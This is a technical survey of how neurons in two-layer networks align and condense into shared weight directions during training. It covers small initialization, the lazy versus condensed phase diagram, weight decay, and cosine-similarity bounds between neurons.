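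$$G(u) = u \cdot D(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x_i),$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $D(u)$ is the pull on a neuron pointing that way. $G$ measures how well such a neuron's output matches the labels. Neurons with positive output weights turn so as to increase $G$, and neurons with negative output weights turn so as to decrease it. They settle at its local maxima and minima, which Maennel and colleagues call extremal vectors. There the pull lies along the neuron's own direction, or exactly against it, and no longer turns it.

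All directions with the same active set share one $D$, so $G$ is linear within that set of directions and has at most one extremal vector there. For a given training set, neurons can therefore move toward only finitely many directions, however many neurons the network has, so in a wide enough network many neurons must move toward the same direction.

The activation function also affects how many directions the neurons gather along. Tanh is nearly linear near zero, so when a neuron's weights are small, its slope is nearly the same for every input, and training pushes all the neurons in the layer along the same line. Xu and colleagues trained a network of 100 tanh neurons to fit a sine curve, and the neurons gathered along one pair of opposite directions early in training. With $z\tanh(z)$, which behaves like $z^2$ near zero, they gathered along two pairs.

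A puzzle about interpolation led Maennel and colleagues to the theory. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on five points whose values alternated between 1 and 0. Such a network can fit almost any curve through the points. It produced irregular curves when the initial weights were larger, but usually joined the points with straight lines when they were small. The places where individual neurons switch on moved and lined up while the loss stayed nearly constant, before the loss fell.

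Their theorem assumes infinitesimal initial weights, which they note is too strict to describe practice. If all the labels are positive and the inputs lie inside the unit ball (leaving aside the constant 1 appended for the bias), there is only one extremal vector, so the final network is no more expressive than a single neuron and usually can't fit the data. With small but finite initial weights, some neurons have not yet reached the extremal vector when the loss starts to fall, and these can later grow in other directions.

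### Bounds on the alignment time

Neurons with finite initial weights must align within a time of order $\ln(1/\text{scale})$, before they grow large enough to affect the output. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) point out in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* that Maennel and colleagues gave no upper limit on how long alignment takes.

Min and colleagues supply one for classification into two classes. They assume that any two inputs from the same class have a positive cosine similarity and any two from different classes have a negative one. Let $\mu$ be the smallest absolute value among these cosines. With $n$ training examples, they prove that within a time of order

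$$\frac{\log n}{\sqrt{\mu}}$$

every neuron either fires on all the examples of one class and none of the other, or fires on nothing. The bound covers the time to reach a common active set, and neurons in the same group may still be some way apart at that point. But they now share the same pull, and it keeps bringing them together. As training continues, the weight matrix's stable rank falls to at most 2 in the limit. Stable rank is a measure of how many directions carry most of a matrix's weight, and it is 1 when all the rows are parallel.

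The proof requires initial weights below roughly $e^{-n\log n/\sqrt{\mu}}$ for a given width. If we ignore the unspecified constants, 100 examples with $\mu = 0.25$ would require weights around $10^{-400}$, smaller than a computer's standard number format can store. The requirement allows for a worst case in which all $n$ examples make a neuron grow throughout the alignment time. Min and colleagues also ran experiments on handwritten digits with ordinary small random weights, and the results agreed with the theory. The proof therefore probably requires much smaller weights than are needed in practice.

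Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, drop the assumption about classes and cover regression as well. If $\lambda_0$ is the initialization scale, they follow the neurons up to the time

$$\tau = \frac{\varepsilon \ln(1/\lambda_0)}{D_{\max}},$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the length of the strongest pull and $\varepsilon$ is any number between 0 and 1/3. At time $\tau$ all the weights are still small, and nearly every neuron either points along an extremal vector or is inactive on all the data. For neurons feeling the strongest pull, the remaining misalignment is of order $\lambda_0^{\varepsilon}$. With $\lambda_0 = 10^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, that is 0.06 times a constant that depends on the data.

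The theorem excludes neurons that start pointing almost exactly against their pull, because these can take arbitrarily long to turn. It also requires that $G$ have no saddle points, where a neuron could get stuck for a long time. How small $\lambda_0$ must be depends on the data but not on the number of neurons, so the result still holds for infinitely wide networks. There are often very few extremal vectors for neurons to turn toward. Boursier and Flammarion find that all but one of the earlier studies of complete training runs involved only one or two, and the remaining study involved four.

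Strong alignment can also prevent a network from fitting its data. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for three training points, which can be placed at roughly −1, 0 and 1 with targets of about 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly with a V-shaped function. But the only extremal vector is the label-weighted average of the inputs, which lies almost entirely along the bias coordinate. All the active neurons with positive output weights turn towards this vector and then behave as one neuron, so the network converges to a nearly flat line at a height of about 0.7. Even in an infinitely wide network, no neurons remain to form the two arms of the V.

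The failure requires small initial weights, with each neuron's output weight at least as large in magnitude as the norm of its weight vector. Because training conserves the balance between the two, this condition prevents any output weight from changing sign. In this example, the neurons that contribute to the output have cosines close to 1, but the network doesn't fit three points.

### Why the number of groups grows

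In most networks, the neurons don't stay in a single group. Xu and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 100 neurons and initial weights of about $10^{-4}$ on a function made of four ReLU pieces. The neurons first gathered in a few directions, and the number of directions increased during training. Xu and colleagues describe this increase as typical in experiments, but it hasn't been proved.

The growth equation suggests why this happens. An aligned neuron's length grows like $e^{\|D\|t}$, so the groups under the strongest pull become large first. If one group has a pull of 1 and another has a pull of 0.5, and both start at length $10^{-4}$, the second is only at 0.01 when the first reaches length 1. The first group then changes the residuals, and therefore $G$, so the neurons that are still small turn toward other directions, as in Town and colleagues' case of perpendicular inputs.

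Maennel and colleagues show that every function a network can reach from infinitesimal weights could also be built by adding one neuron at a time and training to convergence after each addition. They tested this account on handwritten digits by training a network greedily, starting with a few neurons and adding more as needed. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary gradient descent when there were many training examples but clearly worse when there were fewer, so the account leaves out something that matters in ordinary training.

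The cosine similarities between a layer's neurons therefore depend on when they are measured, and two neurons with a cosine near 1 early in training may still end up in different groups.

### The phase diagram

How small the initial weights must be depends on the width of the network, because a wide layer can produce a large output from many small contributions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, map this dependence. They write the network as

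$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x),$$

with a scaling factor $\alpha$. The initial output weights have standard deviation $\beta_1$, and the entries of the initial weight vectors have standard deviation $\beta_2$. Two exponents describe how these quantities change with the width $m$:

$$\gamma = \lim_{m\to\infty} -\frac{\log(\beta_1\beta_2/\alpha)}{\log m}, \qquad \gamma' = \lim_{m\to\infty} -\frac{\log(\beta_1/\beta_2)}{\log m}.$$

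A larger $\gamma$ means that each neuron's initial contribution to the output shrinks faster as the network widens. A larger $\gamma'$ means that the output weights start smaller relative to the incoming weights. Luo and colleagues measure movement by the distance that all the weight vectors together travel, divided by their initial length:

$$\mathrm{RD}(t) = \frac{\|W(t) - W(0)\|}{\|W(0)\|}.$$

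They prove two limits for the largest value of RD during training:

- If $\gamma < 1$ or $\gamma' > \gamma - 1$, it tends to 0 as the width grows. This is the lazy regime, which they call linear.
- If $\gamma > 1$ and $\gamma' < \gamma - 1$, it tends to infinity. This is the condensed regime.

On the boundary between the two, the relative movement stays finite.

A rough estimate explains both conditions. To produce an output of about 1, $m$ equal neurons must each have $|a_k|\,\|w_k\| \approx \alpha/m$. If $\gamma < 1$, this product is already larger for a typical neuron at initialization, so small coordinated changes are enough to fit the data. If $\gamma > 1$, it is smaller, so the weights of at least some neurons have to grow.

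Because of the conserved balance, the square of a neuron's output weight and the squared length of its weight vector change by the same amount. Suppose the output weight starts at 0.01 and the weight vector at length 1. If both squares gain 0.0099, the output weight grows tenfold to 0.1 while the weight vector lengthens by only 0.5%. When $\gamma' > \gamma - 1$, the network can therefore fit the data through its output weights alone, and its weight vectors stay roughly where they started. Otherwise the weight vectors must also grow many times over.

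Luo and colleagues illustrate the difference with 1,000 neurons and four training points, setting $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the average contribution needed from each neuron is only about 0.03, and the trained weight vectors lie very close to the initial ones. At $\gamma = 1.75$, the average is about 178, which means weight vectors with lengths of around 13 if each neuron's output weight and weight vector are equal in size. The neurons with large contributions gather in a few directions.

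The table shows where some initialization schemes fall on the diagram, using the exponents that Luo and colleagues calculate. The neural tangent kernel and mean-field scalings are standard in theoretical work, and the others are common in practice.

| Initialization | $\gamma$ | $\gamma'$ | Regime at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, He | 1/2 | 1/2 | lazy |
| Neural tangent kernel | 1/2 | 0 | lazy |
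| Xavier | 1 | 0 | boundary |
| Mean-field | 1 | 0 | boundary |

None of these is in the condensed regime. But the exponents describe an infinitely wide two-layer network with a fixed input dimension, and a network of finite width has no sharp boundary between regimes. The theorems also cover only how far the weights move. A large RD means that the original directions no longer dominate, but the weights could in principle still point in many different directions. The evidence that they gather in a few directions throughout the condensed regime comes from experiments.

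### Condensation from large weights

The diagram describes training without regularization. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, start from weights large enough for the lazy regime and add weight decay, a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of all squared weights. Because the penalty shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step, it changes the neurons' directions only indirectly, through its effect on the residuals.

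Weight decay keeps pulling the output towards zero, so a small residual must remain to hold the output up. Once the network has fitted the data, this residual is roughly

$$r \approx \lambda K^{-1} y.$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix whose entries show how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. Larger weights give a larger $K$ and hence a smaller residual. The residual still pulls on the neurons, according to the residual correlation field

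$$C(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x_i).$$

This field is $G$ with the remaining residuals in place of the labels, and like $G$ it has only finitely many isolated maxima and minima. Xu, Lin and colleagues define the field with the opposite sign, so their neurons with positive output weights move towards minima.

In their main experiment, 200 ReLU neurons learn a function of one variable from four samples, at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The function is flat in the middle and rises at both ends, and two neurons can represent it exactly. The initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.12, $\lambda$ is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1. Training has three stages.

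- **Fitting.** The loss on the four samples reaches its minimum at epoch 447. The neurons still point in widely scattered directions, and the function between the samples is far from the target.
- **Compression.** Up to about epoch 16,000, the weights shrink. $K$ shrinks with them, at first roughly as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so the residuals and the field grow roughly as $e^{2\lambda t}$. The directions begin to narrow but are still spread out at the end.
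- **Condensation.** The neurons' sizes now barely change, but their directions keep converging. By epoch 80,000 they form tight groups, and the learned function closely follows the target.

The error on new inputs falls long after the network has fitted the samples, a delay known as grokking.

The size equation explains why so few directions survive. For a neuron with $a_k = \|w_k\|$, the contribution $A_k = a_k\|w_k\|$ follows

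$$\frac{dA_k}{dt} = 2A_k\,(2C - \lambda),$$

where $C$ is the field in the neuron's direction. The neuron shrinks if $C$ is below $\lambda/2$ and grows if it is above. But growing neurons reduce the residuals and so lower the field, until its highest points settle at $\lambda/2$. Only neurons at those points keep their size. Neurons elsewhere shrink while they turn towards the nearest peak.

The convergence itself is exponential. Let $R_0$ be a lower bound on the height of a peak, and suppose that a group of neurons lies within an angle $d$ of it at time $T$. Xu, Lin and colleagues prove that the largest angle between any two neurons in the group is afterwards at most

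$$e^{-2R_0\cos(d)\,(t-T)}$$

times its value at $T$. In their run the peak heights level off near $\lambda/2$, which gives a rate of about $\lambda$ for a narrow group. At a learning rate of 0.1, the spread then halves about every 6,900 epochs and shrinks roughly 600-fold between epochs 16,000 and 80,000. On the same four samples, the strongest pull at the start of training from tiny weights would turn neurons about 130 times faster. Weight decay brings neurons together much more slowly than early alignment does.

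The theorem has demanding assumptions. From time $T$ on, every neuron in the group must have an output weight exactly equal to the length of its weight vector, and the directions around the peak must all have the same active set. The peak must stay above $R_0$ and drift more slowly than $2R_0\sin d$.

Weight decay helps with the first condition, because it turns the conserved balance into a decaying one:

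$$a_k^2 - \|w_k\|^2 = e^{-2\lambda t}\,\big(a_k(0)^2 - \|w_k(0)\|^2\big).$$

By epoch 16,000, only about 4% of the initial imbalance remains. A second theorem shows that the peaks drift slowly once the neurons' sizes have nearly stopped changing, but it also assumes fixed active sets and exact balance. Neither theorem proves that training will reach such a state, and the evidence that it does comes from the paper's experiments.

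The comparison runs are good evidence that weight decay causes the neurons to condense. With the same large initial weights and no decay, the network fitted the samples quickly but its neurons stayed scattered. With small initial weights (a standard deviation of 0.005) and no decay, the neurons formed two main groups, but fitting took longer. In runs with weight decay on three more complicated targets, the neurons condensed each time, though into more directions than the targets required.

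All these ReLU runs have one input variable, so each weight vector consists of one weight and one bias. In two dimensions, 41% of random pairs have a cosine above 0.8 or below −0.8, so the tightness of the groups is more informative than a high cosine between two neurons. Neurons that never fire on the training data keep their initial directions while they shrink. A cosine map that ignored the size of the weight vectors would count these neurons equally with the rest and make the layer look less condensed than it is. In the same paper, weight decay also aligned the attention weights of a small transformer, but the theory doesn't cover transformers.

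Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, can also produce condensation without small initial weights. Suppose it switches off each hidden neuron with probability 1/2 and doubles the contributions of the rest to compensate. If neuron $k$ would contribute $c_k$ to the output without dropout, the random switching adds $\sum_k c_k^2$ to the expected squared error. One neuron contributing 1 adds 1 to the error, but ten neurons contributing 0.1 each add 0.1. For a given total output, the added error is smallest when the neurons contribute equally on every example, so dropout favours neurons with the same output function. Xu and colleagues describe experiments by Zhang and Xu in which tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer condensed under dropout from ordinary initial weights, and reached a low loss faster than networks that started from small weights.

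## How high or low can the similarity be in theory?

Most theorems on alignment bound how close each neuron comes to some direction. We can use these to bound how close two neurons come to each other, because the angle between two vectors is at most the sum of their angles to any third vector, and at least the difference between those angles.

### From a feature to a pair of neurons

Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, rewrites this fact in terms of cosines. If two neurons have cosines $c_1$ and $c_2$ with a feature, their cosine with each other satisfies

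$$c_1c_2 - \sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)} \;\le\; \cos(w_1, w_2) \;\le\; c_1c_2 + \sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)}.$$

If two neurons each have a cosine of $c$ with a feature, their cosine with each other is between $2c^2 - 1$ and 1. For example, if $c$ is 0.9, the cosine between the neurons is at least 0.62. If $c$ is about 0.707 (an angle of 45 degrees), the neurons can be perpendicular, and if $c$ is lower, they can point in partly opposite directions.

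If two neurons each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the same vector, their similarity to each other can be as low as 0.62. This is 0.38 short of a perfect match, although each neuron is only 0.1 short of matching the shared vector. The shortfall can exceed 0.2 because, as Schubert points out, 1 minus the cosine doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

The cosine reaches its lower limit only when the neurons deviate from the feature in exactly opposite directions. In high dimensions, unrelated deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the neurons is about $c^2$.

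| Each neuron's cosine with the feature | Lowest possible cosine of the pair | Cosine if the deviations are perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.707 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

A large group can't reach the lower limit in every pair, because many deviations can't all oppose one another. Among $n$ neurons that each have cosine $c$ with the feature, the average cosine over all pairs is at least

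$$c^2 - \frac{1 - c^2}{n-1}.$$

For 20 neurons with $c = 0.9$, that is 0.80. With $c = 0.5$ it is 0.21, although a single pair could be as low as −0.5, so the average over a group is a much safer guide than any one pair.

Theoretical papers often bound an error instead of a cosine. Suppose each weight vector lies within a relative error $e$ of a positive multiple of the same direction, meaning that its distance from that multiple is at most $e$ times the multiple's length, with $e < 1$. Its angle to the direction is then at most $\arcsin e$, so two such neurons have a cosine of at least

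$$\cos(2\arcsin e) = 1 - 2e^2.$$

An error of 10% guarantees 0.98, and an error of 50% guarantees only 0.5.

Researchers often know what one neuron detects and want to use its cosine with a second neuron to infer what the second one detects. The same inequality limits the second neuron's cosine with the feature. If the first neuron has a cosine of 0.9 with the feature and the two neurons have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, the second neuron's cosine with the feature is at least 0.62. If the cosine between the neurons is only 0.5 and the first neuron's cosine with the feature is still 0.9, the second neuron's could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. In general, when both known cosines are positive, the inequality guarantees that the third is positive only if their squares add up to more than 1.

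Two similar neurons can also both match a feature poorly. If the first has a cosine of 0.3 with the feature and the two neurons have a cosine of 0.99 with each other, the second neuron's cosine with the feature lies between 0.16 and 0.43. So the similarity between two neurons doesn't show that either has learned a particular feature. For that, we need to know separately what one of them detects.

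### The ceiling when training barely moves the weights

In the lazy regime, weight vectors stay near their random starting points, and in high dimensions these are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two neurons start exactly perpendicular, and each moves by at most a fraction $r$ of its starting length. Neither can turn by more than $\arcsin r$. For $r$ up to 0.707, their cosine is therefore at most

$$\sin(2\arcsin r) = 2r\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

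This ceiling is about 0.10 for $r = 0.05$, 0.20 for $r = 0.1$ and 0.57 for $r = 0.3$. At $r = 0.707$ it reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out.

The cosine reaches the ceiling only if the neurons turn directly towards each other. If training adds the same vector to both, perpendicular to their starting weights and 5% as long, their cosine is only about 0.0025. A cosine of 0.5 between two wide neurons that started perpendicular is therefore good evidence that at least one of them moved far from its starting weights.

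This doesn't hold for small kernels, which can start out similar by chance. Two 3×3 kernels that start with a cosine of 0.8 and each move by 5% end up with a cosine between 0.74 and 0.86. Comparing the cosine before and after training distinguishes similarity that was already there from similarity that training produced.

The ceiling also requires a limit on how far each neuron moves, but the phase diagram's theorem limits only the total movement of the weights. If all the neurons start with equal length and the total relative movement is RD, the share of neurons that move by more than a fraction $r$ of their starting length is at most $(\mathrm{RD}/r)^2$. With RD = 0.01, up to 4% of neurons could move by more than 5%. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, that is 400 neurons, enough to form a tight group in a network that counts as lazy.

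### Splitting a weight vector into pattern and noise

Theorists work out how close a neuron comes to a pattern by splitting its weight vector into the parts that gradient descent has added. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced this signal-noise decomposition to study when a network that fits its training data perfectly also does well on new data.

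In their model, each input consists of two patches. One contains the pattern $\mu$ multiplied by the label $y_i = \pm 1$, and the other contains Gaussian noise $\xi_i$ perpendicular to $\mu$. Each neuron applies the same weights to both patches. The output weights are fixed during training, at $+1/m$ for $m$ neurons and $-1/m$ for the other $m$. The activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^q$ with $q > 2$, which is easier to analyse than plain ReLU.

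Every gradient step adds only multiples of $\mu$ and the noise vectors. After any number of steps, neuron $k$'s weight vector is therefore

$$w_k = w_k(0) + s_k\gamma_k\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_{k,i}\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2},$$

where $s_k$ is the sign of its output weight. (The coefficient $\gamma_k$ has nothing to do with the exponent $\gamma$ in the phase diagram.) Dividing by the squared lengths makes the coefficients easy to interpret. Training has changed the neuron's inner product with $s_k\mu$ by exactly $\gamma_k$, and its inner product with $\xi_i$ by approximately $\rho_{k,i}$. A large $\gamma_k$ means that the neuron has learned the pattern, and a large positive $\rho_{k,i}$ means that it has memorized the noise in example $i$.

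All the coefficients start at zero. Writing $\sigma'$ for the slope of the activation and $|r_i|$ for the size of the residual, each step increases $\gamma_k$ by

$$\frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i|\,\sigma'(w_k \cdot y_i\mu)\,\|\mu\|^2$$

and changes $\rho_{k,i}$ by

$$\pm\frac{\eta}{nm}\,|r_i|\,\sigma'(w_k \cdot \xi_i)\,\|\xi_i\|^2,$$

with a plus sign if the example's label matches $s_k$ and a minus sign otherwise. The pattern coefficient can grow through many examples at once, but each noise coefficient grows through only one. With enough examples, a weak pattern can therefore outgrow strong noise.

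Cao and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^q$, where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR is roughly the length of the pattern divided by the length of a noise vector. If this quantity is large enough, at least one neuron of each sign learns the pattern, the noise coefficients stay small, and the network does well on new data. If it is small enough, neurons memorize the noise instead, and the loss on new data stays high even as the training loss approaches zero. With $q = 3$ and 1,000 examples, the change between these outcomes occurs when the pattern is about a tenth as long as a noise vector, ignoring logarithmic factors.

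### Neurons that learn the same pattern

These theorems bound the coefficients rather than the cosines between neurons, but the angle rule connects the two. The learned part of the weight vector is $w_k - w_k(0)$. Its pattern component has length $\gamma_k/\|\mu\|$. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another in high dimensions, so the noise component has a length of about $\sqrt{\sum_i \rho_{k,i}^2/\|\xi_i\|^2}$. The relative error $e$ is the length of the noise component divided by the length of the pattern component.

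If two neurons have the same output sign and an error of at most $e$, their learned parts have a cosine of at least $1 - 2e^2$. For $q = 3$ and $\gamma_k$ around 1, the paper's conditions keep $e$ below roughly $1/(m^2\sqrt{n})$, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With $m = 10$ and $n = 100$, this bound is 0.001, so the learned parts are almost exactly parallel. If the neurons have opposite output signs, their learned parts have a cosine close to −1, because one class contains $\mu$ and the other contains $-\mu$.

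The cosine bound holds for any two neurons that both learn the pattern, but the theorem guarantees only one such neuron of each sign, and a pair needs two. With $q = 3$, a neuron's response to the pattern grows at a rate proportional to its square, so small differences at the start become very large. By the time one neuron's response has grown a hundredfold, a neuron that started with half the response has only doubled its own.

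Even then, the complete weight vectors can remain nearly perpendicular. The proof requires the initial weights to exceed a minimum size, which makes the initial part at least about $n \cdot \min(\mathrm{SNR}, 1)$ times as long as $1/\|\mu\|$, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 examples and an SNR of 0.2, this factor is about 200. If $\gamma_k = 5$, the pattern component is a fortieth as long as the initial part, and two such neurons have a cosine of about 0.0006. Longer training hardly raises the cosine, because $\gamma_k$ grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps.

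Both neurons nevertheless respond strongly to the pattern. Their initial weights are long but almost perpendicular to $\mu$, so they add length to the weight vectors without adding much to the response. This is possible because the theorem assumes an input dimension above about $m^4n^4$ when $q = 3$. For 10 neurons of each sign and 100 examples, that is $10^{12}$, whereas a small colour image has 3,072 input dimensions.

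In this setting, researchers who compare only the final weights would miss the similarity. They could find it by subtracting each neuron's initial weights, if those were saved. The full weight vectors become similar only if the initial weights are small or weight decay shrinks their contribution.

### Neurons that learn different patterns

If two patterns are perpendicular and each neuron lies within a relative error $e$ of its own pattern, the neurons' cosine lies between $-2e\sqrt{1-e^2}$ and $2e\sqrt{1-e^2}$. The upper limit is the lazy ceiling with error in place of movement. At $e = 0.1$, the cosine is between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.

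The range shifts if the patterns are similar. With a cosine of 0.5 between the patterns and the same 10% error, the neurons' cosine can be from 0.32 to 0.66. With a cosine of 0.9 between the patterns, it can reach 0.97. Theoretical models usually exclude this case by making the patterns perpendicular. Real patterns, such as two edges at slightly different angles, often overlap, so two neurons can have a high cosine while each accurately detects a different pattern.

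Proving that each neuron is nearly perpendicular to the other's pattern limits the similarity between two neurons less than proving that each closely matches its own. *Random Feature Amplification* (2022) shows, for data in clusters, that a neuron tied to one cluster centre stays almost perpendicular to the other centre. But two neurons tied to different centres could still share a component that belongs to neither centre. If the centres are perpendicular, and each neuron has a cosine $c$ with its own centre and zero with the other, the cosine between the neurons can be as high as $1 - c^2$. This maximum is 0.19 for $c = 0.9$ and 0.75 for $c = 0.5$.

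A neuron can also learn several patterns at once. If the patterns are perpendicular and equally long, and noise and initial weights are negligible, the cosine between two neurons equals the cosine between their lists of pattern coefficients. For example, neurons with coefficients (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, even though they respond most strongly to different patterns. The next section covers an extreme case, averaging over several patterns.

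The coefficients depend on how common each pattern is. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies training that draws the representations of related inputs together and pushes others apart. In its model, some neurons specialize in one pattern while others learn a mixture, and a pattern's coefficient is proportional to its frequency relative to the most common pattern. A pattern one fifth as common would then have a coefficient of about 0.2. If one neuron has learned only the common pattern and another has learned both, their coefficients are (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), so their cosine similarity is 0.98. Most researchers would call two neurons this similar duplicates, even though only one of them has learned the rare pattern.

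The training labels also affect the similarity. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) also assume perpendicular patterns and fixed output weights. They prove that broad labels such as "cat" and "dog" teach a network only the common patterns well, whereas labels for individual breeds also teach it the rarer, breed-specific ones. If two neurons for different cat breeds each combined the common cat pattern with their own breed's pattern in equal parts, their cosine would be 0.5. If the same images had broad labels and the neurons learned only the common pattern, their cosine would be near 1.

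### What memorized examples add

Memorized noise can lower or raise the cosine, depending on whether the neurons memorize the same examples. Take two neurons with the same output sign. Let $S$ be the length of each neuron's pattern component, $N$ the length of its memorized noise and $I$ the length of its initial part. If these parts are nearly perpendicular to one another and the two neurons' initial parts are unrelated, then

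$$\cos(w_1, w_2) \approx \frac{S^2 + fN^2}{S^2 + N^2 + I^2},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the memorized noise that the neurons have in common, measured by squared length. For neurons that learn different, perpendicular patterns, the $S^2$ in the numerator disappears.

Suppose the noise vectors are ten times as long as the pattern, and each neuron memorizes 100 examples as strongly as it has learned the pattern ($\gamma_k = \rho_{k,i} = 1$). Then $N$ equals $S$. If we ignore the initial weights, two neurons that have learned the same pattern but memorized entirely different examples have a cosine of 0.5. If half their memorized examples are the same, the cosine is 0.75.

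With no common pattern, $S$ is zero and the cosine of the learned parts is $f$, as in the overlap formula. Two neurons that each memorize a random half of the examples therefore still reach a cosine of about 0.5.

Two neurons can keep much of their similarity even if they memorize the same examples with moderately different strengths. In one step of a proof, Min and colleagues compare the plain sum of a class's examples with a weighted sum whose weights range from 0.5 to 1.5. They show that the cosine between the two sums is at least 1/3 whenever no two examples have a negative inner product. If the examples are perpendicular and equally long, this minimum rises to 0.87.

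"Noise" in these models can also contain useful information. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extend the model to several classes with perpendicular patterns, use plain ReLU, again fix the output weights, and let each class's noise vary more along some directions than others. They prove that a class's neurons respond more strongly to training noise from their own class than to noise from other classes, and that this can help the network classify unusual examples correctly. In a simulation with five classes in 1,000 dimensions, test accuracy was nearly optimal even when the patterns had almost no length, provided each class's noise was stretched enough along one direction.

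This noise is symmetric around zero, so a class's noise vectors have no average direction for neurons to learn, but they can still make neurons more similar. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average noise vector among those on which neuron $k$ fires is proportional to $\Sigma w_k$. If the noise varies equally in all directions, this average points along $w_k$, so on average the neuron's weight vector grows without turning. If the noise varies most along one axis, the weight vector turns towards whichever end of the axis it started closer to. Two neurons of the same class can then finish with a cosine near 1 or near −1.

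Xu and Chen also prove a limit on how far a layer can collapse. For each class, take the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors of its $m$ neurons, and multiply it by the matrix that generates the class's noise. The product has rank at least $0.9m$, so the weight vectors can't all lie exactly along a few directions. Random initial weights span many directions, and training on a small dataset adds too few new ones to cancel them. The proof requires more than ten times as many neurons per class as training examples, so it doesn't cover their simulation, which had 100 neurons per class and 500 examples.

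A weight matrix can have high rank even when the cosines between its neurons are high. If 1,000 neurons share a component of length 1 and each has its own perpendicular component of length 0.01, the matrix has full rank but every pair has a cosine of 0.9999. The theorem rules out exact copies throughout the layer but allows large groups of neurons that we couldn't tell apart with any practical measurement.

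## Does a shared direction mean a single shared feature?

Neurons can share a direction because they have all learned one pattern, or because they have all learned the same mixture of several patterns. In both cases, the cosines between them are near 1. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that ordinary training can produce the same mixture in every neuron that supports a given class, even when the layer has enough neurons for each pattern to have its own.

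### Averages of several patterns

In the model, the inputs fall into $k$ clusters. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are perpendicular to one another and have length $\sqrt{d}$, and each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise of about the same length. Some clusters belong to a positive class and the rest to a negative class, and the labels give only the class. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The output weights are fixed, positive for half the neurons and negative for the other half, and gradient descent trains the incoming weights and biases from a very small initialization.

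Li and colleagues prove that after enough steps, every neuron with a positive output weight satisfies

$$w \approx \lambda \sum_{j \in J_+} \frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and $\lambda$ is the same for all these neurons. The neurons with negative output weights converge in the same way to the sum of the negative centres. The relative error is small enough that two neurons of the same class have a cosine near 1, and two neurons of different classes have a cosine near 0. This settles, for fixed output weights, a conjecture that Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had made for networks that train both layers.

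The sum of $K$ perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with each of them. If a class has five clusters, each of its neurons therefore has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with any single centre, an angle of 63 degrees. The neurons share a feature in the sense that they all detect one direction, but that direction isn't a pattern in the data. The neurons respond equally to all five patterns, so their responses don't distinguish one from another.

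In 3072 dimensions, a cosine of 0.45 is about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline. A researcher who compared these neurons with only one of the five centres would therefore find a highly significant match and might mistake them for detectors of that pattern alone. The researcher would see the mixture only by comparing the neurons with all five centres.

The result depends on which examples each neuron fires on and on the size of the residuals. Because the noise vectors are as long as the cluster centres, a random neuron fires on some examples from every cluster. The first gradient step therefore adds a multiple of every centre in the neuron's own class and subtracts a multiple of every centre in the other class. The initial weights are so small that, after this step, each neuron fires on all the training examples of its own class, and all the neurons of that class receive the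 same update. The residuals then keep the mixture even. If predictions are less confident for one cluster, its residuals are larger, so its centre gains weight faster until it catches up with the others.

The outcome was different in Town and colleagues' case of perpendicular inputs, where a neuron that stops being active on an example never becomes active on it again. Examples in a cluster share a centre, so training on the few that activate a neuron soon makes it active on the rest.

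### The same inputs with more detailed labels

Li and colleagues also analyse training on the same inputs when each label names the input's cluster. The network then has one output per cluster, and each output sums the responses of its own small group of neurons. They prove that every neuron converges to the direction of its cluster's centre.

Suppose a layer of 20 neurons is trained on inputs from ten clusters, five in each class. With two-class labels, 90 of the 190 pairs of neurons have a cosine near 1. With cluster labels, only ten pairs do, and the other 180 have cosines near 0. The layer trained on cluster labels has learned more about the same inputs, even though fewer of its neurons' weight vectors are similar.

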